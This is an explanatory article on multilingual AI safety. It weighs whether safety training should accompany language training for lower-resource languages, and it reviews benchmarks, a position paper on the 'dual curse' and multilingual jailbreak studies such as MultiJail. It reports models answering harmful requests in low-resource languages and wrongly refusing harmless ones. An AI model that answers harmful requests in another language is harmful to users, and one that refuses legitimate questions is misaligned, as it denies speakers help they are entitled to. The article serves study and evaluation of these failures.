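# Should safety alignment and language competence be developed together for lower-resource languages?

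## Lower-resource languages, safety training and how each is measured

Developers train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, mostly on text from the web. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (August 2026) puts English at nearly half of all web addresses, while some languages with hundreds of millions of speakers have far less text than their number of speakers would suggest.

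A lower-resource language is one with little digital text and few annotated datasets for training models, however many people speak it. Models tend to be both less competent and less safe in these languages. Language competence is how well a model understands and writes a language and does tasks in it. Safety alignment is the training that makes a model decline harmful requests and avoid harmful output while still helping with legitimate requests. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025) describes a large gap in both for most languages outside a small dominant group. Competence and safety come largely from different stages of training, which can happen months apart and sometimes at different organisations, so a model can have one without the other.

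### How a model acquires a language

The first and largest stage is pretraining. The developer splits a huge collection of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. Training slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce its prediction errors. The model isn't taught grammar or vocabulary separately, so how well it learns a language depends mainly on the text in that language and on whatever carries over from related languages.

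Most languages have very little text available for training models. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) describes a public collection of non-English web text for pretraining, filtered from 96 snapshots of the web from 2013 to 2024. It covers 1,868 language-script pairs, but only 203 of them have at least 10,000 documents. In 70% of the pairs, more than half of the documents come from Bible or Wikipedia sites. Scripture and encyclopedia entries can teach a model vocabulary and sentence structure, but they contain little of how people write to each other, let alone how someone would phrase a dangerous request.

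Splitting text into tokens already puts some languages at a disadvantage. A tokeniser, the program that does the splitting, builds its vocabulary from sample text. If a language is rare in the sample, the tokeniser splits its words into many small fragments, and the model needs more steps to read or write the same sentence. Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Aya*, tried to correct for this in a small open model from the company Cohere that covers 70 languages. They weighted the tokeniser's sample by language family and script as well as by amount of data. Their tokeniser needed markedly fewer tokens than competing ones for scripts such as Khmer and Ge'ez, which is used to write Amharic.

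A developer who wants to add a language to an existing model rarely starts over. The usual first step is continued pretraining, which repeats the original prediction task on text in the new language. Further training to make an existing model competent in a particular language is called language adaptation. In *BYOL*, Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026) describe a recent method from Microsoft, which they tried on Chichewa and Māori. Real text was scarce, so they machine-translated English educational pages into the target language. They then used a language model to rewrite all the text more clearly, removed toxic material, and mixed in some English so that the model would not lose its English.

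A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Instruction tuning trains it on pairs of a request and a good answer, so that it learns to produce the answer when it gets the request. Somebody has to write these pairs, so they are much scarcer than plain text, and for many languages developers translate them. Salamanca and colleagues translated requests into each missing language, had three larger models answer some of them, and had one of the three combine the best parts of the answers. They chose the model that combined the answers partly for its safety, so some of the small model's caution may come from it. Translated requests keep an English framing, so they rewrote a portion with local references. English still made up the largest share of every training mixture because some of the data existed only in English.

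Model merging, finally, combines the weights of separately trained models without further training. It works when the models descend from the same pretrained base. Each one's difference from the base is then a long list of numbers, and a developer can add several such lists together. In the version that Zamir and colleagues use:

merged model = base + α × (instruction-tuned model − base) + β × (language model − base)

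The factors α and β weight the two differences. The first difference is meant to carry over the general model's instruction-following and safety behavior, and the second is meant to carry over the new language.

### How a model acquires safety behaviour

The simplest safety training works like instruction tuning, with added examples that pair a harmful request with a refusal. The developer also includes harmless requests with full answers, because a model trained only on refusals will learn to refuse everything.

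Written examples cannot cover every case, so developers also train on preferences. People, or a model following written guidelines, compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a score that predicts these choices. In the standard formulation, the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is

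P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where r is the reward model's score. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of two points means that the judge picks A about 88% of the time.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of answers that scored well, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains directly on the marked pairs, without a separate reward model. It makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, compared with a frozen copy of the model from before this stage.

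A language can be absent from any of these steps. All of the example refusals may be in English, and the people who compare answers may not read Yoruba. The reward model is a language model, so its scores are unreliable in languages it understands poorly. A Yoruba speaker then depends on cross-lingual safety transfer, where safety behaviour the model learned in one language also appears in another that had little or no safety training.

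Few developers report doing safety work in several languages. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, looked at the top models on the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena. Of the 24 that came with a technical report, 20 supported a wide range of languages, but only five reports mentioned safety training and adversarial testing in several languages. In academic research, English-only safety papers at the main computational linguistics conferences outnumbered the rest by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024.

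### Which languages count as lower-resource

The best-known scale of language resources is from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020). It sorts nearly 2,500 languages into six classes by the number of labelled datasets in two large catalogues and the number of Wikipedia pages, which stands in for the amount of unlabelled text. The table gives the paper's figures, with class descriptions condensed from their restatement in *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022).

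| Class | Resources | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
| 1 | Some plain text, hardly any labelled data | 222 | 1.0 billion | Bhojpuri, Fijian |
| 2 | A small set of labelled datasets | 19 | 300 million | Zulu, Lao |
| 3 | Strong web presence, too little labelled data | 28 | 1.1 billion | Indonesian, Hebrew |
| 4 | Much plain text, less labelled data | 18 | 1.6 billion | Russian, Korean |
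| 5 | Plenty of both | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Japanese |

The scale predates current language models, and Zamir and colleagues propose a simpler one based on the number of words a language has in FineWeb2. A language is extreme-low-resource with up to 5 million words, low-resource with up to 2 billion, mid-resource with up to 100 billion, and high-resource above that. They consider direct training infeasible for extreme-low-resource languages because models trained on so little text give "unintelligible outputs", so they put a translation system in front of an English-centred model instead.

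Neither scale follows the number of speakers. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) lists Yoruba, with 47 million native speakers, in class 2 and Tajik, with 8.4 million, in class 1. Icelandic has well under half a million speakers, yet FineWeb2 holds about 1.7 billion words of it, just short of the mid-resource tier, compared with 396 million words of Tajik. Yoruba is not among the collection's 80 largest languages, the smallest of which has under 2.5 gigabytes of text. EleutherAI's *Language Data Visualization* estimates that FineWeb, the English companion to FineWeb2, contains 11.5 trillion words, some 29,000 times the Tajik total.

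The word counts may also be unreliable. FineWeb2 lists 844 million words of Moroccan Arabic, but when Penedo and colleagues had native speakers check a sample of the documents that passed the filter, only about 4% were in Moroccan Arabic. Software that sorts web pages by language easily confuses a small language with a larger related one.

Researchers also use the label "low-resource" loosely. Ivanova points out that an earlier study of refusals in 14 languages counted Thai and Polish, along with Yoruba, among its mid- and low-resource languages. Thai is in class 3 and has almost 25 billion words in FineWeb2, roughly sixty times as many as Tajik, so a finding about Thai may not hold for Tajik.

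### How competence varies by language

Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a documentation page for its current Claude models, reports results on Global-MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 42 languages. The table shows four models' scores in five of these languages as percentages of each model's English score.

| Model | Spanish | Hindi | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
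| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 98.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 98.6 | 98.3 | 96.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0 | 98.5 | 97.2 | 96.9 | 93.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98.1 | 96.6 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 87.0 |

The gap has nearly closed in the strongest of these models, at least on this kind of test, but it remains in Haiku 5.5. The change has been fast. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Multilingual support* put Yoruba at 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 52.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5, both models from 2025. Those figures come from a different translated version of the exam, so the comparison is rough.

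Choosing from a list of answers takes less command of a language than writing in it. The benchmark *M-GATE* (August 2026) found that the average translation score for low-resource languages rose from 0.33 to 0.51 over successive model releases. The best recent models reached about 0.74, compared with an average of 0.85 for high-resource languages. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (April 2026) translated text through a chain of languages and back, then had a judge score the result. Gemini-3-Flash averaged 93.0 out of 100 on chains of high-resource languages and 79.4 on low-resource ones. The next-best model scored 64.4 on the low-resource chains, and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B scored 27.8.

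Models show little linguistic ability in the lowest-resource languages. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (October 2026) used a test on which guessing gives 50%. The largest Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 base models scored almost 99% in the best-resourced languages, but every model scored between 60% and 69% in the lowest tier. Post-trained versions did worse than the base models, and the loss was larger in the lower tiers. Safety training is part of post-training, the stages after pretraining, so it may reduce competence most where competence is already weakest. But post-training includes much besides safety training, and the comparison does not separate the effect of each.

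### How researchers test safety across languages

Researchers build most multilingual safety tests by translating a list of harmful requests from English. Ivanova, for instance, used Google's translation service to translate an existing list into Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, then reviewed the translations by hand, relying on fluent Russian and a background in Turkish and Farsi. Translation makes results comparable because the requests are the same in every language, but it also limits the test to harms covered by the English list.

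Localised prompts address that limit because native speakers rewrite the request to fit local usage and circumstances, with the insults, products or laws that a user there would mention. Yong and colleagues note that in South-East Asia, "banana" can be an insult for people of Asian descent whom others see as having adopted Western ways, a meaning that a literal translation misses. Localised prompts take more work, and versions in different languages are no longer strictly equivalent.

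Human judges who speak the language are the natural choice for assessing the answers, but recruiting them for dozens of languages is slow and costly, so many studies use an automated judge. Ivanova used WildGuard, an open classifier that labels whether a request is harmful and whether the answer refuses it. Such a judge may itself perform poorly in the language being tested. When developers run a similar classifier on a live system to check a model's inputs or outputs for harm, it is called a guard model.

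The basic measure is the unsafe-response rate, the share of harmful test requests that the judge decides a model answered harmfully. Some studies report the safe-response rate instead. Salamanca and colleagues report a mean safe-response rate of 91.1% for Tiny Aya on MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful requests. A mean over languages can hide a much lower score in one of them. Yong and colleagues revisited a 2024 test in which Vicuna, an open model from 2023, averaged 69.3 out of 100 for harmlessness across ten languages but scored 18.4 in Bengali.

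A model could bring its unsafe-response rate to zero by refusing every request, so a fair test also needs the false-refusal rate, which is how often the model refuses requests that are legitimate in the user's own setting. To measure it, researchers collect such requests, often ones with alarming words in them (such as how to kill a stalled computer program), and count how many the model refuses.

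When a model is weak in a language, it may repeat the question, slip into another language or produce meaningless strings of words, and these rates handle such answers poorly. The answers aren't refusals, since nothing in them indicates that the model recognised the request as harmful or would decline it if it understood better. They also give the person asking nothing to do harm with. Ivanova defines compliance as one minus the refusal rate, so gibberish counts as compliance and makes the model look dangerous, whereas an unsafe-response rate counts the same gibberish as safe.

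Ivanova's figures for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, show the difference. The model failed to refuse about 24% of the harmful requests in Belarusian, but its attack success rate, the share of attempts that draw out harmful content, was 16%. The other eight points are probably a mixture of garbled text and harmless replies to questions the model misread. Researchers can tell whether a model with a low unsafe-response rate in Tajik is declining the requests or failing to understand them only if they count such answers separately.

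## The argument that safety work should not wait until a language is learned

A model that cannot follow a question in Tajik is of little use to a Tajik speaker, whatever the speaker wants from it. Once it has learned Tajik it can help with homework and with crime alike, unless its safety training also works in Tajik. The argument for not leaving safety until later starts from this point and has four premises:

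1. Competence makes a model usable in a language, and so potentially harmful in it.
2. Safety does not arrive with competence.
3. Adding safety later works worse, or costs more, than building it in from the start.
4. People are exposed to harm in the interval.

### What would support or refute each premise

If learning a language makes a model more dangerous, answers that are both harmful and on-topic should become more common as the model's competence grows while its safety training stays the same. Researchers could test this on successive versions of one model. The premise would be much weaker if people could already get the same material by machine-translating their requests, because the model's own command of the language would then add little.

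To show that a model does not become safe in a language just by learning it, researchers have to compare languages that the model knows about equally well, because a low refusal rate in Igbo may only mean that the model does not understand Igbo. If models with English-only safety training refused harmful requests as reliably in Igbo as in English once they understood both, the premise would be false, because the safety training would have transferred from English.

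The premise about late safety work is the hardest to establish. If a developer adds safety training to a finished Igbo model and it fails, earlier training might have failed for the same reason. A fair test would compare two copies of one base model, trained with the same data and the same amount of computation, where one gets its safety training while it learns the language and the other gets it afterwards. If the two turn out equally safe and useful, the premise is wrong as a claim about training. Late work could still cost more, for instance if the developer has to find and pay Igbo speakers twice.

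The argument assumes that people use a model in a language before anyone has tested its safety there. Assessing their exposure requires knowing when the model became available in that language, when someone first tested its safety there, how many people used it in between, and what happened to them. The assumption is false for any model that the developer withheld until the tests were done.

The premises support different remedies. Even if late safety training works as well as early training, people can be harmed after the model learns the language and before that training is done, but the developer can prevent this by delaying the release. If nobody has access during that time, the only reason to start early is that late safety work is less effective or more expensive.

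### Three meanings of "together"

People who want safety and competence developed together may be asking for any of three things.

| Meaning | What the developer does | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Same training stage | Mixes language and safety data in one stage (joint training) | Experiments comparing joint and sequential training on the same model and data |
| Same project and data collection | Plans and pays for both from the outset and recruits speakers once, in whatever order the training runs | Costs and data quality in projects that did this and in projects that did not |
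| Same condition for release | Offers the model in a language only after it passes tests of both | Unsafe-response rates in released models, harm to users, and the cost of delay |

A high unsafe-response rate in a released model is a good reason to test before release, but it is no reason to think that joint training would have lowered the rate. An experiment in which joint training works better is a reason to train that way, but the resulting model may still be unsafe in Igbo, and someone still has to test it. A team that teaches a model Igbo first and safety second could still satisfy two of the three meanings of "developed together" by having the same speakers write both sets of data and releasing the model only after it passes both the language and safety tests.

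A release condition also needs a usable test. Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 benchmarks published between 2019 and 2026, 27 of them safety benchmarks, in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*. They conclude that the benchmarks remain largely designed for English-dominant settings. A developer who wants to hold an Igbo release to a safety standard may have to build the test first.

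### The two "curses"

Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* that developers should build safety into models earlier than they do now. Their position paper, from the major machine-learning conference ICML, is based on a review of 207 studies. They count only 18 that meaningfully evaluated low-resource languages, and their own breakdown puts 12 of those in a medium-resource group, with languages such as Hindi and Thai, leaving six studies outside that group.

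Research on lower-resource languages describes two problems that their speakers face at once. The "harmfulness curse" is that models which refuse harmful requests in English answer them in a lower-resource language. The "relevance curse" is that the same models follow instructions less well in that language and refuse harmless questions that look dangerous by English-speaking standards. At least 22 countries require automated content moderation, and Lucas and colleagues warn that a government could exploit systems that let real harm through while blocking legitimate speech.

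Most of the numbers come from *The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024), which translated a set of harmful English requests into other languages, put them to GPT-4, and translated the answers back. GPT-4 then labeled each answer as harmful, a refusal, or irrelevant (for example, nonsense or a repetition of the question). Harmful answers and refusals both count as relevant. The "following rate" is the share of all answers that were relevant, and the "harmful rate" is the share of relevant answers that were harmful.

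Lucas and colleagues attribute several statements to this study that are not in it. One is their opening claim that GPT-5 produces ethnic slurs and anti-Chinese conspiracy theories in Javanese but refuses in English, and that it turns away a Javanese-speaking student who asks about the mass killings of 1965–66 in Indonesia. Shen and colleagues finished their first experiments in August 2023, two years before GPT-5 came out. They tested GPT-4 and LLaMA-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, and report nothing about slurs or the killings. All their test requests were malicious, so they could not have observed a model refusing a legitimate one. Later in the position paper, Lucas and colleagues make the same claims about GPT-4 instead, and they repeat both Javanese examples without a source in the slides for their conference talk. Some model may well behave this way, but the study they cite does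 not show it.

Shen and colleagues report a following rate of 79% and a harmful rate of 34% for Javanese. So of every 100 answers, 79 were relevant, and about 27 of those were harmful.

The headline comparison, 1% harmful answers in English against 35% in low-resource languages, also needs correcting. The table behind it has no English row. Harmful rates range from 0% to 2% in its nine high-resource languages, including Chinese and Turkish, and from 25% to 38% in its nine low-resource languages. The low-resource average is 30%, although Shen and colleagues give 35% in their text. With irrelevant answers included in the total, about 22% of GPT-4's answers in the low-resource languages were harmful.

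The harmfulness curse still holds after these corrections, at least for GPT-4 in 2023, because a gap between 2% and 25% is far too wide to come from rounding or a few bad translations. The evidence for the relevance curse is weaker. A lower following rate means that GPT-4 more often misunderstood harmful requests or answered them with nonsense. This failure of competence doesn't show whether the model wrongly refuses harmless questions, which is the part of the relevance curse that matters most to the political argument. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that their main figures rest largely on this one study and need independent replication.

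### The pretraining bottleneck

Lucas and colleagues explain the curses by what they call a pretraining bottleneck, citing Shen and colleagues' results for LLaMA-2-7B. Before safety training, the model gave harmful responses at similar rates in high- and low-resource languages, 77.4% and 80.4%. After Meta's safety training, the rates were 35.6% and 57.0%, so the gap opened during alignment. A reward model that Shen and colleagues trained on translated preferences chose the better answer in 63–66% of pairs in high-resource languages but only 49–50% in low-resource ones, no better than chance.

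If a reward model's scores are unrelated to answer quality, reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards bad answers as often as good ones. Lucas and colleagues conclude that safety training after pretraining is "structurally ineffective" in these languages and that safety has to be part of pretraining.

The evidence fits this account only in part. The reward model that performed near chance was Shen and colleagues' own, so it cannot explain the gap left by Meta's training, which used different reward models. Meta's training also cut the harmful rate in low-resource languages by 23 points, a large effect for a supposedly ineffective method. The relevance gap also predates alignment, since the base model's following rate was already 33.0% in high-resource languages and 24.8% in low-resource ones.

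The reward model's failure may be a reason to teach the language first, though Lucas and colleagues take it as a reason to move safety into pretraining. Shen and colleagues think the reward model failed because the model it was built on had seen too little text in lower-resource languages. They suggest adding more such text to pretraining, which amounts to teaching the languages better. If they are right about the cause, a model must learn a language before it can be aligned in it. A model that barely knows Igbo will learn little from Igbo safety examples at any stage.

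In a small experiment, Shen and colleagues gave the same safety fine-tuning to LLaMA-2-7B and to ALMA, a version of it with further pretraining on multilingual text. ALMA's harmful rate was 2.4 points lower in both low-resource and high-resource languages, so the gap between them stayed at 13.2 points. If a shortage of low-resource text were the main cause of the gap, the extra text should have narrowed it. But the test is weak. ALMA's following rate in low-resource languages was only 1.6 points higher, so the extra pretraining may not have taught it enough to narrow the gap.

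Even if competence has to come first, that is only a reason not to combine it with safety training in the same stage from the start. A developer could still collect Igbo preference data while the model is learning Igbo and hold back its release until it passes a safety test.

### Three findings that would refute it

Lucas and colleagues name three results that would prove the bottleneck hypothesis wrong, which lets others check whether it can be refuted in practice.

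*M-RewardBench* cannot be used to test whether a multilingual reward model trained only on high-resource data is as accurate in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, because it includes no low-resource languages. Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) built the benchmark by translating an English test of reward models into 23 languages. Each item has a request and two answers, and the reward model has to pick the answer that people preferred. Gureja and colleagues rate all 23 languages as high- or mid-resource, and none is below class 3 on the scale of Joshi and colleagues.

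Lucas and colleagues also cite this benchmark for the 49–50% accuracy figure, which it does not support. Average accuracy across all the reward models tested ranged from 62.8% in Arabic to 68.7% in Portuguese. General language models prompted to choose the better answer lost about 3% on average between English and the other languages, while purpose-trained classifiers lost more than 8%. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy stayed between 81.9% and 85.2% in all 23 languages. A classifier built on a 7-billion-parameter model that performs near chance is therefore poor evidence about reward models in general, although these results do not cover lower-resource languages such as Igbo or Kamba.

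Reinforcement learning with a multilingual reward model would also refute the argument if it matched the gains from safety context distillation "without pre-training intervention". In safety context distillation, a teacher model writes refusals while following a safety instruction, and a second model trains on those refusals without the instruction. Lucas and colleagues describe this as a pretraining method and credit it with cutting harm by 78–89%. *Aya Model* (2024), their source for it, describes it as fine-tuning, which takes place after pretraining. So their best example of early safety work was done after pretraining. By their own figures, it worked almost as well in low-resource languages (78%) as in high-resource ones (85%), which is strong evidence against the claim that late methods cannot work in low-resource languages.

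The last would be a fix to tokenisation that closed the accuracy gap on its own. This is possible in principle, but a new tokeniser requires extensive retraining, so it is hard to change only the tokenisation.

### The test on English dialects

Lucas and colleagues also tested 20 guard models, with between 22 million and 120 billion parameters, on sorting harmful from harmless text in 50 dialects of English. Dialects share most of their pretraining text with Standard American English, so a safety gap between them cannot come from translation or a different script.

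Without any extra training, accuracy was 82.8% on standard English and averaged 67.1% on the dialects, with a low of 55.6% on White Zimbabwean English. The appendix attributes these figures to a single model, Qwen3Guard-8B, the strongest of the 20 in this condition. Adding eight worked examples to the prompt reduced the average gap between standard English and the dialects from 15.7 points to 1.8, but mainly because accuracy on standard English fell to 67.7%. Fine-tuning on dialect text raised accuracy to 97.4% and reduced the gap to 0.2 points or less.

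Lucas and colleagues found that, after fine-tuning, the models still missed harmful text 5.6 to 6.4 percentage points more often in six dialects, including Nigerian, Jamaican and African American English. They read this as proof that alignment cannot fully make up for gaps in pretraining.

The remaining gap matters to the people who speak those dialects, but training after pretraining removed nearly all of the overall difference. We would expect the opposite if there were a bottleneck. Lucas and colleagues first attribute the remaining gap to the pretraining text, then to the alignment objective, and these causes would need different remedies. A guard model also only classifies text, so we cannot infer from its accuracy in Nigerian English whether a chatbot would refuse a harmful request in that dialect, let alone in Hausa.

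They cite Lucas, Murtagh and colleagues (2026), *DIA-HARM*, as their source for the dialect work, though that paper's main experiments are different. They tested whether 16 detectors could tell disinformation from true reports in dialect text that a program had generated using grammatical rules. On human-written material, most detectors trained only on standard English lost between 1.4 and 3.6 points of F1, a score that penalises both misses and false alarms. Training on dialect text brought one badly failing detector from 87.3% to 97.1%, so here too, later training recovered most of the loss. The choice of pretrained model also mattered, even among multilingual models. Of two detectors pretrained on many languages, one averaged 97.2% when trained on one dialect and tested on another, while the other averaged only 39.8%.

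### Proposals and replies

Lucas and colleagues make three proposals, which roughly match the three meanings of "together".

For training, they want to include safety in pretraining, using purpose-built collections of safety text far smaller than ordinary pretraining data. They also recommend model merging. Neither method would require more general text in low-resource languages, and they say this would fully separate safety training from capability training. That is hard to reconcile with their own explanation of the problem, because if the reward model fails due to poor knowledge of the language, a small collection of safety text will not fix that.

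The proposal for data and planning is that affected communities help specify what counts as harm. Speakers can supply local euphemisms that English-trained filters miss and point out harmless topics that models tend to refuse. Communities would also have the right to say no, or to allow research but forbid commercial use. This follows the example of Te Hiku Media in New Zealand, where Māori communities kept control of their language data.

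They propose that developers report together, for each language and locale, how often attempts to draw out harmful content succeed and how often the model refuses requests that the community considers legitimate. Fluent speakers would review the results. A test set of 20 to 25 languages would include at least two from each of Joshi and colleagues' classes, and developers would publish the gap between English and every other language. If a model misses the threshold, developers should disclose this in its documentation, but the proposal would not ban its release. Developers would also have to state which languages a model supports, which they do not routinely do now.

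Only the training proposal depends on the bottleneck. The reasons for involving speakers and for publishing results by language would still hold even if every model learned safety best in a separate, final stage.

They also answer three alternative views. One is that larger models will solve the problem. They reply that English benchmarks will mostly detect improvement in English, that scaling amplifies whatever data is already plentiful, and that reward models stay at chance in low-resource languages "regardless of model scale". Shen and colleagues' study doesn't support the last point, because it used only one size of reward model. In M-RewardBench, Llama 3.1 averaged 63.8% with 8 billion parameters and 75.5% with 70 billion. Competence has also improved quickly since then, as Anthropic's exam results for Yoruba show. The scaling view has therefore been largely right about competence, at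 least in the languages that developers test, but separate evidence is needed to show whether safety has kept pace.

Others would translate every request into English and filter it there. Lucas and colleagues object to the cost and to the loss of cultural context. Still others argue that any universal safety standard imposes one culture's values on the rest. In response, Lucas and colleagues propose a common minimum for grave harms, such as child sexual abuse material and instructions for weapons, and would let communities decide the rest. This works less well where a community is divided. For example, some Indonesians may see an account of the 1965–66 killings as overdue history, while others may see it as incitement.

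### The case for waiting, and what waiting costs

The bottleneck evidence is one argument for teaching the language first. Another is that separate safety work may be unnecessary. If refusals learned in English carry over as a model comes to understand Igbo, the best way to make it safer in Igbo may be to train it on more Igbo text. The people who could write Igbo safety data are often the same few who could write other Igbo data, so time spent on one is lost to the other. The 23-point fall after Meta's training is only a hint of transfer, because Meta did not disclose which languages its safety data covered. If almost none of the gap remains when competence is equal, a developer needs to test in Igbo but may not need to train separately for safety in it.

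The remaining argument for releasing early is that delay withholds a useful tool. Lucas and colleagues do not discuss delay, but they point out that wrongful refusals deny people legitimate help, encourage them to switch to a dominant language (which leaves less text in their own), and drive them towards less regulated alternatives. Their account applies almost unchanged to withholding a model, which has all of these effects for every request.

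The use of alternatives matters most for the premise about exposure. An Igbo speaker who cannot use a withheld model may instead use an open model that nobody has tested in Igbo, or a general one that picked up some Igbo from the web without anyone deciding to offer it. The new model should therefore be compared with whatever people would use in its place. Holding it back protects nobody if the substitute is just as unsafe and less competent, but prevents real harm if people have a safer substitute or none at all. A community that does not want the model loses little from the delay. Lucas and colleagues estimate neither the harm from early release nor the benefit lost by delay, so their case does not settle how long a developer should wait.

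How much is at stake also depends on the length of the wait. The wait is long if a developer starts looking for Igbo speakers to write and judge safety tests only after language training has finished. If the same speakers do that work while the model is still learning, the tests are ready when the model is, and the only delay is the time needed to run them and fix any problems. Planning the two together therefore makes a release condition less burdensome, even if safety training still follows language training.

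## How safety behaviour differs across languages in released models

Most of the evidence that language competence does not automatically bring safety comes from tests of released models. Researchers give a model the same harmful requests in several languages and compare its answers. They have found gaps in safety between languages since 2023, but their size depends heavily on the model, and some models are least safe in English.

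### ChatGPT and GPT-4 in 2023

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, looked at people who write to a chatbot in their own language without trying to get round its safeguards. In a pilot, they machine-translated 15 harmful requests into 30 languages and gave them to the June 2023 version of ChatGPT. The average unsafe-response rate rose from about 11% to 55% as the amount of text available in a language fell. These rates are high partly because the 15 requests, from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, were meant to be hard to refuse.

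For the main test, Deng and colleagues added 300 requests from a collection that Anthropic published, and native speakers translated all 315 into nine languages. The resulting dataset, MultiJail, is still in use. They call a language high-resource if it makes up more than 1% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1%. The table gives the unsafe-response rates.

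| Model (June 2023) | English | Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese (high) | Arabic, Korean, Thai (medium) | Bengali, Swahili, Javanese (low) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.6% | 4.3% | 11.3% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4 | 1.0% | 3.6% | 4.1% | 10.2% |

Deng and colleagues conclude that speakers of low-resource languages are about three times as likely to encounter harmful content as speakers of high-resource languages other than English. The rate in low-resource languages was more than ten times the English rate for GPT-4 and more than twenty times for ChatGPT.

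Much of ChatGPT's unsafe-answer rate in low-resource languages comes from Bengali, where 28.3% of its answers were unsafe. Its average for Swahili and Javanese is about 8.3%, which is below the medium-resource group. GPT-4's rates are more even across these languages, and its low-resource average without Bengali is still 8.9%.

These rates measure how the models respond when someone asks for something harmful in plain Bengali. They do not measure how often a Bengali speaker encounters harmful content in daily use, because nearly all of the test requests were harmful, while most of what people ask a chatbot is not.

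### A statistical model that separates the causes

A model may have a high unsafe-response rate in Javanese because it refuses too little in every language, because the requests are hard to recognise as harmful, because it is less safe in Javanese on all kinds of requests, or because it fails on a few requests only in Javanese. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure these causes separately.

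Zhang and colleagues put the MultiJail requests to 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, most of them small, fast models such as GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. They ran each model under up to four settings for how randomly it picks words, giving 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every request ten times in each of ten languages, producing 1.9 million responses in total. GPT-5.2 graded the responses from 1 (step-by-step help with the harm) to 5 (a clear refusal), with 0 for incoherent or missing answers. The researchers counted grades of 4 and 5 as safe and 1 to 3 as unsafe, and excluded the zeros, which were 0.7% of the data.

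Their method, item response theory, comes from the design of exams. A pupil's chance of getting a question right depends on the pupil's ability and the question's difficulty. Here the pupil is a model configuration, the question is a harmful request, and a safe answer counts as correct:

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the same curve that turns a difference in reward scores into a probability. Four of the quantities matter most:

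- θ (theta) is the configuration's general safety, whatever the language.
- β (beta) is how hard the request is to handle safely in English.
- γ (gamma) is the extra difficulty that a language adds to every request, for every model.
- τ (tau) is the extra difficulty of one request in one language, once the model has allowed for the rest.

The term δ adjusts for a configuration that is unusually safe or unsafe in a particular language, and α measures how sharply a request separates safer configurations from less safe ones. In English, γ, τ and δ are all zero.

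Suppose, hypothetically, that α is 1, δ is 0, a configuration has θ = 2 and a request has β = 0. The chance of a safe answer in English is σ(2), or 88%. In a language with γ = 0.5, it falls to 82%. If this request also has τ = 3 in that language, perhaps because its key word has no good equivalent, the chance is 18%. An average over many requests would show slightly weaker safety in that language, but not that this request fails most of the time.

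The answers alone cannot separate γ from τ, because raising γ by one and lowering every τ in that language by one leaves the predictions unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore picked the 40 requests that behaved most alike across languages as "anchors" and held their τ close to zero. For the remaining 275, they assumed that most τ values are small and a few may be large.

The method for choosing anchors was tested on simulated data, where it was known which requests were really harder in another language. It worked almost perfectly when as many requests were easier as harder. But when half of the requests were harder and none were easier, 60% of the chosen anchors were bad, which is worse than picking at random. In a simulation closer to the real data, with 59% of the differences in one direction and 41% in the other, at most 27% of the anchors were bad. The estimates of γ and τ are therefore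 least reliable for a language in which safety fails across a wide range of requests, the case that most worries people who want earlier safety work.

The full model still predicted well for a language left out of the fitting, ranking a safe response above an unsafe one 87.5% of the time, while predictions from each language's average rate did no better than chance. It was weaker when Zhang and colleagues left out one developer's models, predicting slightly less well than a simple lookup of each request's average in each language.

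### Models that are least safe in English

In 22 of the 61 configurations, English had the highest unsafe-response rate of all ten languages.

| Family | Unsafe-response rate across ten languages | Configurations least safe in English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 4.2–6.6% | 0 of 12 |
| Claude | 2.3–4.4% | 2 of 5 |
| Gemini | 3.5–11.8% | 0 of 24 |
| Grok | 5.3–28.1% | 16 of 16 |
| DeepSeek | 2.9–3.0% | 4 of 4 |

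The 22 cases are not independent, because different settings of the same model behave similarly. With one setting per model, English was the least safe language for 6 of 16 models.

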